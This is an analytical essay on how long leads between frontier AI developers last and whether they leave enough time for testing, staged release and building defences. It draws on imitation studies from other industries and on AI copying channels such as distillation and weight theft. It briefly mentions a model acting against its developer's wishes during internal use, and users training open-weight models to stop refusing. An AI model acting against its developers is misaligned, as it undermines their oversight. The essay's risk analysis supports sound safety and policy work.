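# How long leads in frontier AI last, and whether that is long enough to test and prepare

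## What counts as a lead, and what has to fit inside it?

An AI developer has a lead while its model can do something that no other developer's model can. The models discussed here are large general-purpose systems that write text and code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States build them, as do Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China, and new generations appear within months of each other. Some of their new abilities are dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's account of the model's abilities and risks, describes a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The same skill can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of partners.

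Other developers eventually reach the same ability, and some of them are less careful. Until they do, the first developer, governments and the operators of exposed systems can test the model and prepare for the ability to spread. But "lead" can mean any of four quantities, which can differ by a factor of five for the same pair of models.

### Closed and open-weight models

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of general capability reached by a given date. Most frontier models are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through services that the developer controls, such as a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set by training, anyone can download, run and modify.

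The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes several benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can run a model without sending data to its maker and adapt it to their own tasks, and some safety research depends on having the weights. But nobody can undo a release, because copies spread to private machines where the developer can't delete them or see how people use them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives this as the main reason for care before release. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but users with the weights can often train it to stop refusing.

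According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), assessors can judge a closed model as its provider runs it, with monitoring and refusals in place, but should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of it through further training. An open-weight model can therefore become dangerous at a lower published score than a closed one.

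### Four measures of one lead

This example uses two invented models, Heron and Finch, and a capability scale measured in points. On 1 March the best model in the world scores 110, and the frontier then rises by 2.5 points a month. On 1 July one company announces Heron, a closed model that scores 120, and another releases Finch, an open-weight model that scores 110.

| Measure | Definition | Heron and Finch |
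|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | The difference between two models on one scale at one date | 10 points |
| Lag | The time since the frontier stood where the follower stands now | 4 months |
| Catch-up time | The time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level | about 8 months |
| Time at the top | How long the leading model stays the highest scorer before any rival passes it | 6 weeks |

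Heron's time at the top is so short because a third company releases a closed model in mid-August that scores 121 points. Finch plays no role in this, and its developer is no closer to 120 than before.

The difference between lag and catch-up time needs more explanation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of two rival AI powers, splits a follower's progress into two parts. One is the follower's own research, which adds a steady amount each month. The other is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader, and it closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. Suppose that Finch's developer gains half a point a month by its own research and a fifth of the remaining gap by learning from Heron. At first that makes 2.5 points a month, as fast as the frontier moved in the spring, and at that speed it would draw level in four months. But there is less to learn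 as the gap closes. After four months Finch's developer is still about three points short and gains little more than one point a month. With own research *a*, diffusion share *δ* and gap *G*, Gan's formula for the catch-up time is

*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*),

which here gives 5 × ln 5, or about eight months. In Gan's own scenario a lag of six months goes with a catch-up time of twelve. Both figures are judgments that Gan took from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured them.

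The formula assumes that the leader stops improving. If Heron's developer keeps adding 2.5 points a month and its rival keeps learning from each new model, the gap stays at ten points, but the rival passes 120 after only four months. It then has all the abilities that made Heron dangerous in July, so a steady lead does not prevent a fixed level of ability from spreading.

Real cases show the same divergence. When Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the newsletter article *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put its lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. It also forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after that model's April launch, depending on the trend line used. The forward-looking figure is uncertain because computing power, talent and the help that AI itself gives to research are hard to predict. The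 backward-looking figure has a smaller problem. Models are released at intervals, so a follower's score seldom matches an older frontier model's exactly, and the analyst must either use the nearest models above and below it or fit a curve through all of them.

The size of a lead also depends on the scale used to measure it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on general benchmark scores. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity. The same gap can also be expressed in time or in points. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, open-weight models in early 2026 trailed by four months, or 8 points.

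Leads look shortest when measured by how long a model stays in first place. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a report on the same data, puts the median stay since then at about seven weeks. But the company that takes first place may be just as careful as the one that loses it, so seven weeks is a poor guide to how soon a dangerous ability becomes free for anyone to use.

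### The dates that matter

For testing and preparation, the useful way to describe a lead is as a sequence of dates:

1. The capability exists inside a company.
2. The company's tests of the model end.
3. Selected users get access.
4. The public gets access.
5. A rival company matches the capability.
6. An open-weight model matches it.

The order can vary. Tests may continue after the first outside users have access, and a rival may catch up before any public release. Some models never leave the company, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) distinguishes internal use before a release from internal use that lasts for a model's whole life.

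Mythos Preview shows how far apart the early dates can be. Anthropic staff began using an early version widely on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. Partners got access six weeks later, on 7 April. The public got similar general abilities in a different product, Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June by scaling01's count of days. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later model in the series, explains that vetted organisations can apply for the Mythos models, while everyone else gets Fable models, with safeguards that block or limit them in risky areas such as cyberattacks and biology.

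The evaluation window is the time from when a developer first has a model with a dangerous capability until an equally capable model is available without comparable tests or safeguards. Three kinds of work have to fit into it. The developer and outside experts must run dangerous-capability evaluations, which are tests of whether the model can do or assist something severely harmful. Staged release, in which access widens from a few trusted users to the public, takes time of its own. And defenders must build defences, for example by repairing software or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The condition is

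testing + staged release + defences − time saved by working in parallel ≤ evaluation window.

Suppose Heron's developer finished it on 1 May and tested it for two months before announcing it, that staged release takes three months, and that building defences takes six. Done one after another, these steps take eleven months. If Finch's developer needs eight months from July to match Heron and publishes the weights at once, the window is ten months, from May to the following March, so the work does not fit. If defenders start as soon as the first trusted users have access, the work takes eight months and fits. But if the frontier keeps moving and the open-weight match therefore comes in November, the window shrinks to six months, and work on defences would have to start the day Heron is finished, before anyone has tested it.

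Starting that early can make sense, but it requires people to know what is coming. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period in which society can foresee what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, and can still prepare, an "adaptation buffer". A good forecast makes that period start earlier, because defenders can begin before the model exists, and a delay in open release makes it end later. Other steps are harder to overlap. A company has to judge whether public use is safe before it can learn from that use, and defenders need at least some test results to know what they are defending against.

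### When the window opens

Outsiders seldom know when a capability first existed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates frontier models, objects that laboratories develop models in secret and announce them only on release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that developers use models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. The public learned of Mythos Preview in April, but staff had been using an early version since February. A model also gains its abilities gradually during training, so even the developer may learn only from later tests that the model has passed a given threshold.

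Laboratories may keep more of their progress internal in future. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what laboratories would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected the laboratories to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller models taught by it, in which case the products on the market would be a poor guide to what the company has. Others said that leaks, a habit of boasting, and the money to be made from release work against secrecy.

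Some law now applies during this period. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for reports on the risks of internal use, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* explains. Outsiders still find it difficult to judge the models themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that this also makes it hard to estimate how much harm thieves could do with a stolen model.

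The developer can start testing a secret model on the first day, but a hospital or power company that learns of it six weeks later has six weeks less to prepare. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than the one analysts calculate from release dates, and scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing could account for another month.

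The evaluation window measures the time before others can misuse an ability, so it doesn't account for harm caused by the model itself. A model that acts against its developer's wishes could do damage during training or internal use, before the window opens and before any rival or criminal has the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, makes this argument in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and some evaluators want outside testing to start during training for this reason.

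### Which follower closes it

When the window ends depends on who catches up. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) defines reproduction as another actor producing a model that performs at least as well. That definition includes both guarded and unguarded models, which have very different effects. A rival company may match Heron, test its own model as thoroughly and keep it behind the same kind of controls. The first company then no longer decides alone how fast the ability spreads, and it may feel pressure to hurry, but a criminal still cannot get an unguarded copy. The window ends when an open-weight model matches Heron, because anyone can then get a copy without safeguards. It would also end if a closed rival matched Heron but skipped the tests and safeguards, or if someone stole and published Heron's weights.

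A careful rival may match a model without announcing it, so the match may be as hard to date as the original. The record suggests that the British laboratory DeepMind had its language model Gopher only seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, well before DeepMind said anything about it. Open-weight matches are easier to date because the release is public. They count from the release of the weights rather than the announcement, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. Moonshot AI, for example, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for the end of the month.

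Even then, outsiders may gain Heron's July abilities before Finch's developer reaches an equal score. If they can add five points to an open-weight model by further training, Finch's developer need only reach 115. With Heron's developer standing still, that takes about two and a half months instead of eight. But a very large open-weight model needs expensive hardware, so poorer attackers may have to wait. Toner observes that it often takes only a couple of years before a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a good gaming chip.

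AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time", meaning the time before the open-weight release. In July 2026 it estimated that defenders with access to the best closed models have about four to seven months before others might get the same cyber capabilities without the same safeguards. When only selected users have access, other defenders have to prepare for a model they cannot yet try.

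## How quickly are innovations copied in other industries?

The four to seven months that AISI estimated for cyber capabilities would be a short lead in most other industries. Research executives who answered an American survey in 1983 typically thought that a rival would need one to three years to duplicate a major new product. Other published figures on the speed of copying run from under a year to more than thirty years. Technologies differ, but economists have also timed four different events:

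1. News leaks out: rivals learn what a company is developing, or how its new product works.
2. A rival has a working copy.
3. A rival sells its own version.
4. Users adopt the innovation in place of what they had before.

The imitation lag is the time between an innovation's introduction and a rival's working equivalent, and it corresponds to catch-up time in AI. Years can pass between a rival learning how an innovation works, selling its own version, and seeing that version widely used. A drug company might work out the composition of a rival's new medicine in a few months, but it would still need approval before selling its own version, and doctors might be slow to prescribe it.

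### How soon rivals find out

The American economist Edwin Mansfield began measuring the spread of technology around 1960 and did much of the early work on imitation. His *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) used data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

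Many products take longer than 18 months to develop, so rivals often hear of a project well before launch. They can then start on their own version, although at that stage they may know little more than the project's goal.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business about how companies learn about each other's technology. The managers rated each way of learning about a competitor's new product from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Independent research scored highest at 5.0, ahead of taking the product apart (4.8) and licensing the technology (4.6). Patents, publications and hiring the innovator's researchers all scored about 4, and conversations with the innovator's staff scored 3.6. For new production processes, the score for taking the product apart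 fell to 4.1, since a rival can buy the product but usually can't see the factory.

Companies learn about a competitor's work largely by doing their own research. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports a similar pattern among countries. Those that spend heavily on research in an industry tend to start making its new products early, even when somebody else invented them.

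Citations suggest that knowledge travels more slowly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) examines 230,000 scientific papers that the 200 leading American R&D companies published between 1981 and 1999. The most common lag before one company cited another's work was 3.3 years for papers and 4.8 years for patents.

These figures come from a fitted curve. The chance that a paper cites another paper *L* years older is proportional to

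exp(−*β*₁*L*) × [1 − exp(−*β*₂*L*)],

where *β*₁ is the rate at which work goes out of date and *β*₂ the rate at which knowledge of it spreads. If *β*₂ is small, citations peak after about 1/*β*₁ years and the average lag is about twice that. A peak at 3.3 years therefore goes with an average of between six and seven years.

But a citation doesn't show when somebody first learned of the work. Journals take time to review papers, and researchers keep citing useful results for years. Even citations to papers from the researchers' own company, which they could presumably have read before publication, peaked after 1.8 years. Citations to other companies' papers peaked a year and a half later than that. This gap is probably a better guide to how long knowledge takes to pass between firms, and it is close to Mansfield's figures. Patent citations are even harder to interpret, because examiners and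 attorneys often choose them.

Adams and colleagues also found that the same science took about twice as long to reach the slowest industries as the fastest. It spread quickly in drugs and biotechnology, electrical equipment and communications, but slowly in metals and machinery. Industries with large research programmes tended to get it sooner, which agrees with what the managers told Levin and colleagues about learning through research.

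### From knowing to having a working copy

Knowing how a product works is only part of being able to make it. In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of the cost and time of imitation. Their data covered 48 new products from major firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries of the northeastern United States. Other firms had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating companies estimated the cost and time of imitating the other 14.

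Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, defines imitation time and cost broadly. Imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's applied research to the day its product goes on sale. Imitation cost includes research, a pilot plant or prototype, factory equipment and the start of marketing. On average, the imitator spent about 65 percent as much money as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long.

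Products varied widely around both averages. For about half of them, the imitator took either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator took. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original work. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to know-how, the detailed technical knowledge a company builds up by developing and making related products. Patents don't reveal it, and outsiders can't easily get it in other ways.

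The 70 percent figure compares the lengths of two projects, so it doesn't give the imitation lag by itself. The lag also depends on when the imitator starts. If the innovator's project takes *T* months, and the imitator starts *s* months after the innovator and takes *r* times as long, then

imitation lag = *s* + *rT* − *T*.

Suppose a product takes 36 months to develop and a rival needs 70 percent of that time, or about 25 months, to imitate it. A rival that hears of the project after 15 months and starts at once will finish in month 40, only four months behind. If it waits for the launch and then spends another year learning how the product works before starting, it will finish in month 73, about three years behind. Mansfield's averages for leakage and imitation are consistent with either result.

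Levin and colleagues asked respondents to estimate how long a competitor would need to duplicate an innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. The table sorts 129 industries by the median answer for new products.

| Type of new product | Within a year | One to three years | More than three years, or no timely copy possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 6% | 50% | 44% |
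| Major, unpatented | 19% | 69% | 12% |
| Typical, patented | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Typical, unpatented | 66% | 30% | 4% |

The reported times for new production processes were similar, though slightly longer in most categories. As a check, Levin and colleagues compared their results with Mansfield's study of leakage. In nine of the ten industries Mansfield studied, the median firm had said that rivals usually needed six to twelve months to learn the nature and operation of a new product. Making a working copy should take at least that long, and in Levin and colleagues' survey it usually did.

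Copying was rarely cheap. For a major unpatented product, the most common answer was that a copy would cost 51 to 75 percent of the innovator's research and development spending. For a major patented product it was 76 to 100 percent, and in a third of industries the median respondent thought a copy would cost more than the original or couldn't be made in time. Guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery were expensive to copy even though patents gave them little protection. Levin and colleagues suggest that such complex products are hard to reverse-engineer.

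In the median industry, respondents thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major new product and six to ten a typical one. That limits competition, but it doesn't necessarily make the lead last longer, because one capable rival is enough to end it.

### Patents, secrecy and a head start

In most industries, patents don't delay copying by much. In the 1981 study, the firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of imitating their patented products by a median of 11 percent. Mansfield puts the increase at about 30 percent for prescription drugs, 10 percent for chemicals and 7 percent for electronics and machinery. (Levin and colleagues, citing the same study, give 20 percentage points for chemicals.) The effect varied widely, and a table in *R&D and Innovation* shows that the cost rose by less than 20 percent for 23 of 33 products but at least doubled for six.

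Rivals imitated about 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. For about half of the innovations, the companies thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months. For about 15 percent, they thought the delay was four years or more.

A patent can even help imitators, since the applicant must disclose how the invention works. Mansfield and his colleagues found two unpatented products that would have been quicker and cheaper to copy if they had been patented, because secrecy protected them better.

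The drug industry is an exception because patent infringement is easier to prove for drugs than for most technologies. As Levin and colleagues point out, it is easy to show that two molecules are identical. It is much harder to show that parts of two complicated machines do the same job in the same way, and a competitor can often design around a machine's patent.

Levin and colleagues also had managers rate the protections, again from 1 to 7. Patents scored 4.3 for products and 3.5 for processes. Lead time, the advantage of being first, scored 5.4 for products and 5.1 for processes. Secrecy scored higher for processes (4.3) than for products (3.6), as one would expect, since customers can inspect a product.

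Eleven years later, secrecy had become much more important. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of American industrial laboratories that received 1,478 replies. Respondents reported the share of their recent innovations for which each protection had been effective. The averages were as follows.

| Protection | New products | New processes |
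|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Manufacturing facilities and know-how | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because companies often protect one innovation in several ways. They may keep it secret during development, then patent part of it and use the head start to win customers.

Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in 33 industries that both surveys covered. Secrecy was among the top two protections for new products in none of these industries in 1983, but in 24 of them in 1994. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different scales, and Cohen and colleagues don't know what caused the change. They note that a company can increase secrecy faster and more cheaply than it can build a factory or gain a lead. In computers and communications equipment, however, lead time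 remained the main protection, effective for 61 and 66 percent of new products respectively.

Levin and colleagues found almost no correlation between how highly an industry rated lead time for protecting profits and how long its innovations took to duplicate, so high ratings don't show that leads are long. A company can earn a lot from a short lead if it wins customers early or gains experience that lowers its costs. This helps explain why companies keep innovating even though others can copy them. But a short lead, even a profitable one, leaves little time to test a dangerous technology or prepare for its spread.

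Patents also do little to stop theft, because they only deter people who worry about being sued. The 1981 study covered legal imitation, so its figures for cost and time don't show how fast a thief could copy an innovation.

### From a copy to the market and to users

Around 1900, competitors took an average of almost 33 years to begin entering the market for a major new product. For products introduced between 1967 and 1986, the average was 3.4 years. These figures come from *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001), which covers 46 products and measures the time from commercial introduction. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and some of it to the growth of markets.

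The early figure of 33 years may overstate how long rivals needed to make a copy, because a competitor able to make the product might have had little reason to sell it in a small market. Still, other evidence shows a change in the same direction. Mansfield reports that 27 percent of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to their subsidiaries in developed countries in 1960–68 were less than five years old, compared with about 75 percent in 1969–78. The companies chose to make these transfers, so the figures measure how quickly they were willing to move a technology abroad rather than how quickly a rival could copy it.

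More recent research pays closer attention to the difference between being able to copy a rival and choosing to. *Revisiting speed of imitation from a competitive dynamics perspective* (Balzano and Giachetti, 2026) reviews studies from several branches of management research. It says that much of this work treated imitation as a single act, and instead describes a process with several stages. A company has to notice what a rival has done, have a reason to respond and be able to carry out the response. A phone maker with a strong design department may reproduce a competitor's new feature within months, while one with fewer resources takes years. But a capable company may also choose to wait, for example to see whether an expensive product succeeds before spending money on its own.

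In some of the studies that Balzano and Giachetti discuss, the traits that made a firm likely to respond to a rival did not reliably make it respond quickly, and firms that made many competitive moves were not necessarily fast. This makes it hard to predict a particular company's speed from its general record.

A long average interval before rivals enter a market may make a lead look safer than it is, because market-entry dates don't show why the rivals took so long. A rival that lacks skilled people or equipment will usually need time to get them, but one that is waiting by choice can start at any time.

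Adoption by users often takes even longer. Mansfield (1961) examined how quickly firms in four industries adopted twelve important innovations. He later summarised the evidence from coal mining, steel, railroads and brewing in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. It generally took more than ten years from the first commercial use of a major new technique, such as the continuous mining machine or a new kind of steel mill, until all the large firms in the industry had begun using it. Firms adopted a technique sooner when it was more profitable and required less investment.

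Companies can take ten years to adopt an innovation even if someone makes a working copy much sooner. A coal company didn't have to invent or copy the continuous mining machine to use one, but it did have to decide that one was worth buying. Slow adoption by the average company also offers little protection against misuse, because a single early user can do harm.

### Secret state technologies

Governments have sometimes tried much harder than companies to keep a technology to themselves. The best-known case is the atomic bomb, which the United States first tested on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American project, followed on 3 October 1952.

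The first Soviet atomic bomb closely followed the design of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet spies had obtained. The Soviet Union still needed four years from the start of its full-scale effort in August 1945, while the American project had taken about three from its start in 1942. The ratio of imitation time to innovation time was therefore above 1, compared with Mansfield's average of 0.7. Much of the Soviet work was finding uranium and building the plants to produce plutonium, which the stolen design did little to speed up.

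The case also shows that outsiders can badly misjudge a rival's progress. American intelligence analysts wrote in July 1949 that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one eight weeks after their report.

Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, took much longer to copy. The American F-117 first flew in June 1981, and the Air Force did not acknowledge it until November 1988. A prototype of Russia's first stealth fighter, the Su-57, flew in January 2010, almost 29 years after the F-117. Part of the theory that American engineers used came from a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, who published it openly in 1962, so the Soviet Union had access to a central idea before the United States built the aircraft. The Soviet collapse in 1991 and the lack of money afterwards account for some of the delay, so a well-funded rival would probably have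 needed less time.

Public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, required no factory or rare material. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out one such system in 1973. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman independently invented essentially the same system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology four years later, in 1977, even though GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997.

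Balzano and Giachetti would not count independent discovery as imitation, because their definition requires a firm to copy an identifiable rival on purpose. But independent discovery spreads a dangerous ability just as copying does. Studies of imitation therefore miss one way a lead can end, and a developer can't rule it out by keeping its methods secret.

### The limits of the evidence

Most of these figures depend on what managers remember or believe. Levin and colleagues asked what was typical in an industry, and respondents from the same industry often disagreed. They disagreed so much about the cost of duplication that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1 percent level. Their answers about time were more consistent and differed significantly between industries in all but one category. In Mansfield's sample, 14 of the 48 imitation times are estimates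 by the company that made the original, which may know its technology well but still overrate how hard it is to copy.

The samples also favour successful products. Agarwal and Gort chose major products, and Mansfield's 60 percent imitation rate leaves out products that failed. Rivals have little reason to copy a failure, so these figures probably overstate how quickly innovations in general are copied. They may be more accurate for innovations that many companies badly want. Failed attempts at copying are harder to correct for. A company that tries to copy a product and gives up leaves no entry date, so the data miss these attempts and make copying look quicker and more certain than it is.

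The figures are old, too. The two surveys of research managers date from 1983 and 1994, and Agarwal and Gort's data end in 1986. Knowledge was already moving faster between companies by then, and the internet has since made papers, designs and software much easier to share. Levin and colleagues surveyed only companies with publicly traded securities, so their survey under-represents small start-ups, which can be important sources of innovation.

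Nearly all of the evidence comes from manufacturing. Mansfield's imitation times include the months spent building a pilot plant, equipping a factory and preparing to sell. A software company can skip most of those steps, although an AI developer still needs large amounts of computing hardware. The published averages combine research and factory work, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the 70 percent ratio.

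## How are AI capabilities copied, and how long have past breakthroughs taken to reproduce?

An AI company that wants to match a rival's model needs computing power, data, experiments and a training run that may last three months. How much of this work it can skip depends on what it learns or takes from the rival.

| Channel | What the follower gets | What it must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that something is possible | A reason to try and a rough direction | The method, data, experiments and a training run |
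| Published methods | A description of the design or the training | Missing details, data, computing power and a training run |
| Conversations and job moves | Know-how, including which ideas failed | Data, computing power and a training run |
| Distillation | A stronger model's answers to train on | A capable model of its own and further training |
| Theft of secrets | Code, designs or training methods | Computing power, usually data, and a training run |
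| Theft of weights | The model itself | Hardware to run it |

### Ideas, people and theft

Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that AI has "four minute mile" effects. In May 1954, Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and John Landy followed 46 days later. Similarly, once one AI laboratory has made a breakthrough, others know that the goal is reachable and put more effort into it. They save the money they might have spent on hopeless approaches, but they still have to find one that works.

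A published method spares other laboratories more of the search for one that works. DeepSeek, for example, has described techniques that reduce the computing power needed to train and run a model. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes many Chinese laboratories building on each other's published work. But papers leave out details, and a technique that works in one model may fail in a larger one. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they still have to do their own research even with access to other people's ideas.

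Researchers also spread knowledge when they talk to friends or change jobs. Lambert writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that staff chat with friends about their models' latest technical secrets. New employees can warn colleagues about experiments that failed at their previous company, which companies rarely publish. Even news of a hire can give rivals a clue about what a company is working on. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) counts OpenAI's recruitment of Noam Brown, known for AI that plans ahead in games such as poker, among the early signs that the company was working on reasoning models.

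This movement of people probably helps rich companies at least as much as poor ones. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A researcher who changes jobs also can't bring the old employer's computers.

Stealing a model's weights removes the need for a training run. Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a copy that anyone could download. Stolen secrets save less time because the thief still has to build something with them. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Companies may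 not notice or disclose a theft, so the known cases are weak evidence of how common theft is.

### What distillation transfers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer writes a large set of questions and tasks, collects the teacher's answers, and trains the student to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

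In the original, stricter sense of distillation, the student model learns from the probability that the teacher model gives to every possible next piece of text. A rival with access only to a public service usually sees just the finished answer, which carries less information. A student can still learn a lot from answers that include the reasoning.

In the best public example, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from its own model, R1. Epoch AI compares the models' scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each piece of text.

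| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but lost most of it on AIME, which has harder problems. On GPQA, it scored little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Judging by MATH alone would therefore greatly overstate how much of the teacher's ability distillation had copied.

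This took surprisingly little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or about four billion tokens in total. Models usually learn from trillions of tokens in their initial training.

### Competing with a tenth of the computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI asks whether companies that spend so much less could compensate by using their computers more efficiently. An efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more, because a technique that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

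Epoch AI expects companies with more computing power to make discoveries at least as fast as those with less. Having less gives a company a reason to take risks on unusual, cheaper designs, but experiments need computing power too. Some inventions also save more at larger scales, which favours whoever can afford the largest models. Google and OpenAI, which developed the modern language model and the reasoning model, both have plenty of computing power.

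Rich and poor AI companies copy each other's methods, since the rich ones read the poor ones' papers too. Even a follower that understood everything about a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would make further progress in the meantime.

Distillation is the most promising of the three approaches because it gives the poorer company something the richer one already has. Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that it could make training several times more efficient across a broad range of abilities. The research institute Ai2, for instance, trained its model Olmo 3 on about a sixth as many tokens as the best comparable open models and still beat them on several benchmarks. Its training combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. In another example, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini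 is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the larger model only about 56 percent of the time.

One of these examples measures a saving in data and the other a saving in model size, and neither converts directly into a saving in computing power. If distillation made a poor company four times as efficient, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would in effect shrink to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI concludes that poorer developers can probably narrow the gap but not close it, though a major algorithmic breakthrough could change that.

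Most of the essay's caveats suggest smaller gains. A much smaller student model can't store everything its teacher has learned, and developers may tune distilled models to do well on particular benchmarks. Leading developers can also restrict their best models to internal use or selected customers. The strongest reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards the successful ones. A teacher's answers can give the student a better start, but the student's developer must still build the practice tasks and pay for the attempts. Lambert also thinks the shift to reinforcement learning has made distillation less important.

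Four months after the essay appeared, Cloutier and colleagues tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found that it scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their combined set of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. Moonshot AI may have overcome its disadvantage, or K3 may be less capable than its benchmark scores suggest.

### The dispute over distillation by Chinese companies

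In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and its terms forbid this use elsewhere. Lambert guesses that each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens. At that length, even ten million exchanges would contain about 100 billion tokens, or about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the Qwen students.

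Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model. If that account is right, a follower can begin to learn from a public release almost immediately.

The alleged numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave these figures:

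| Company | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
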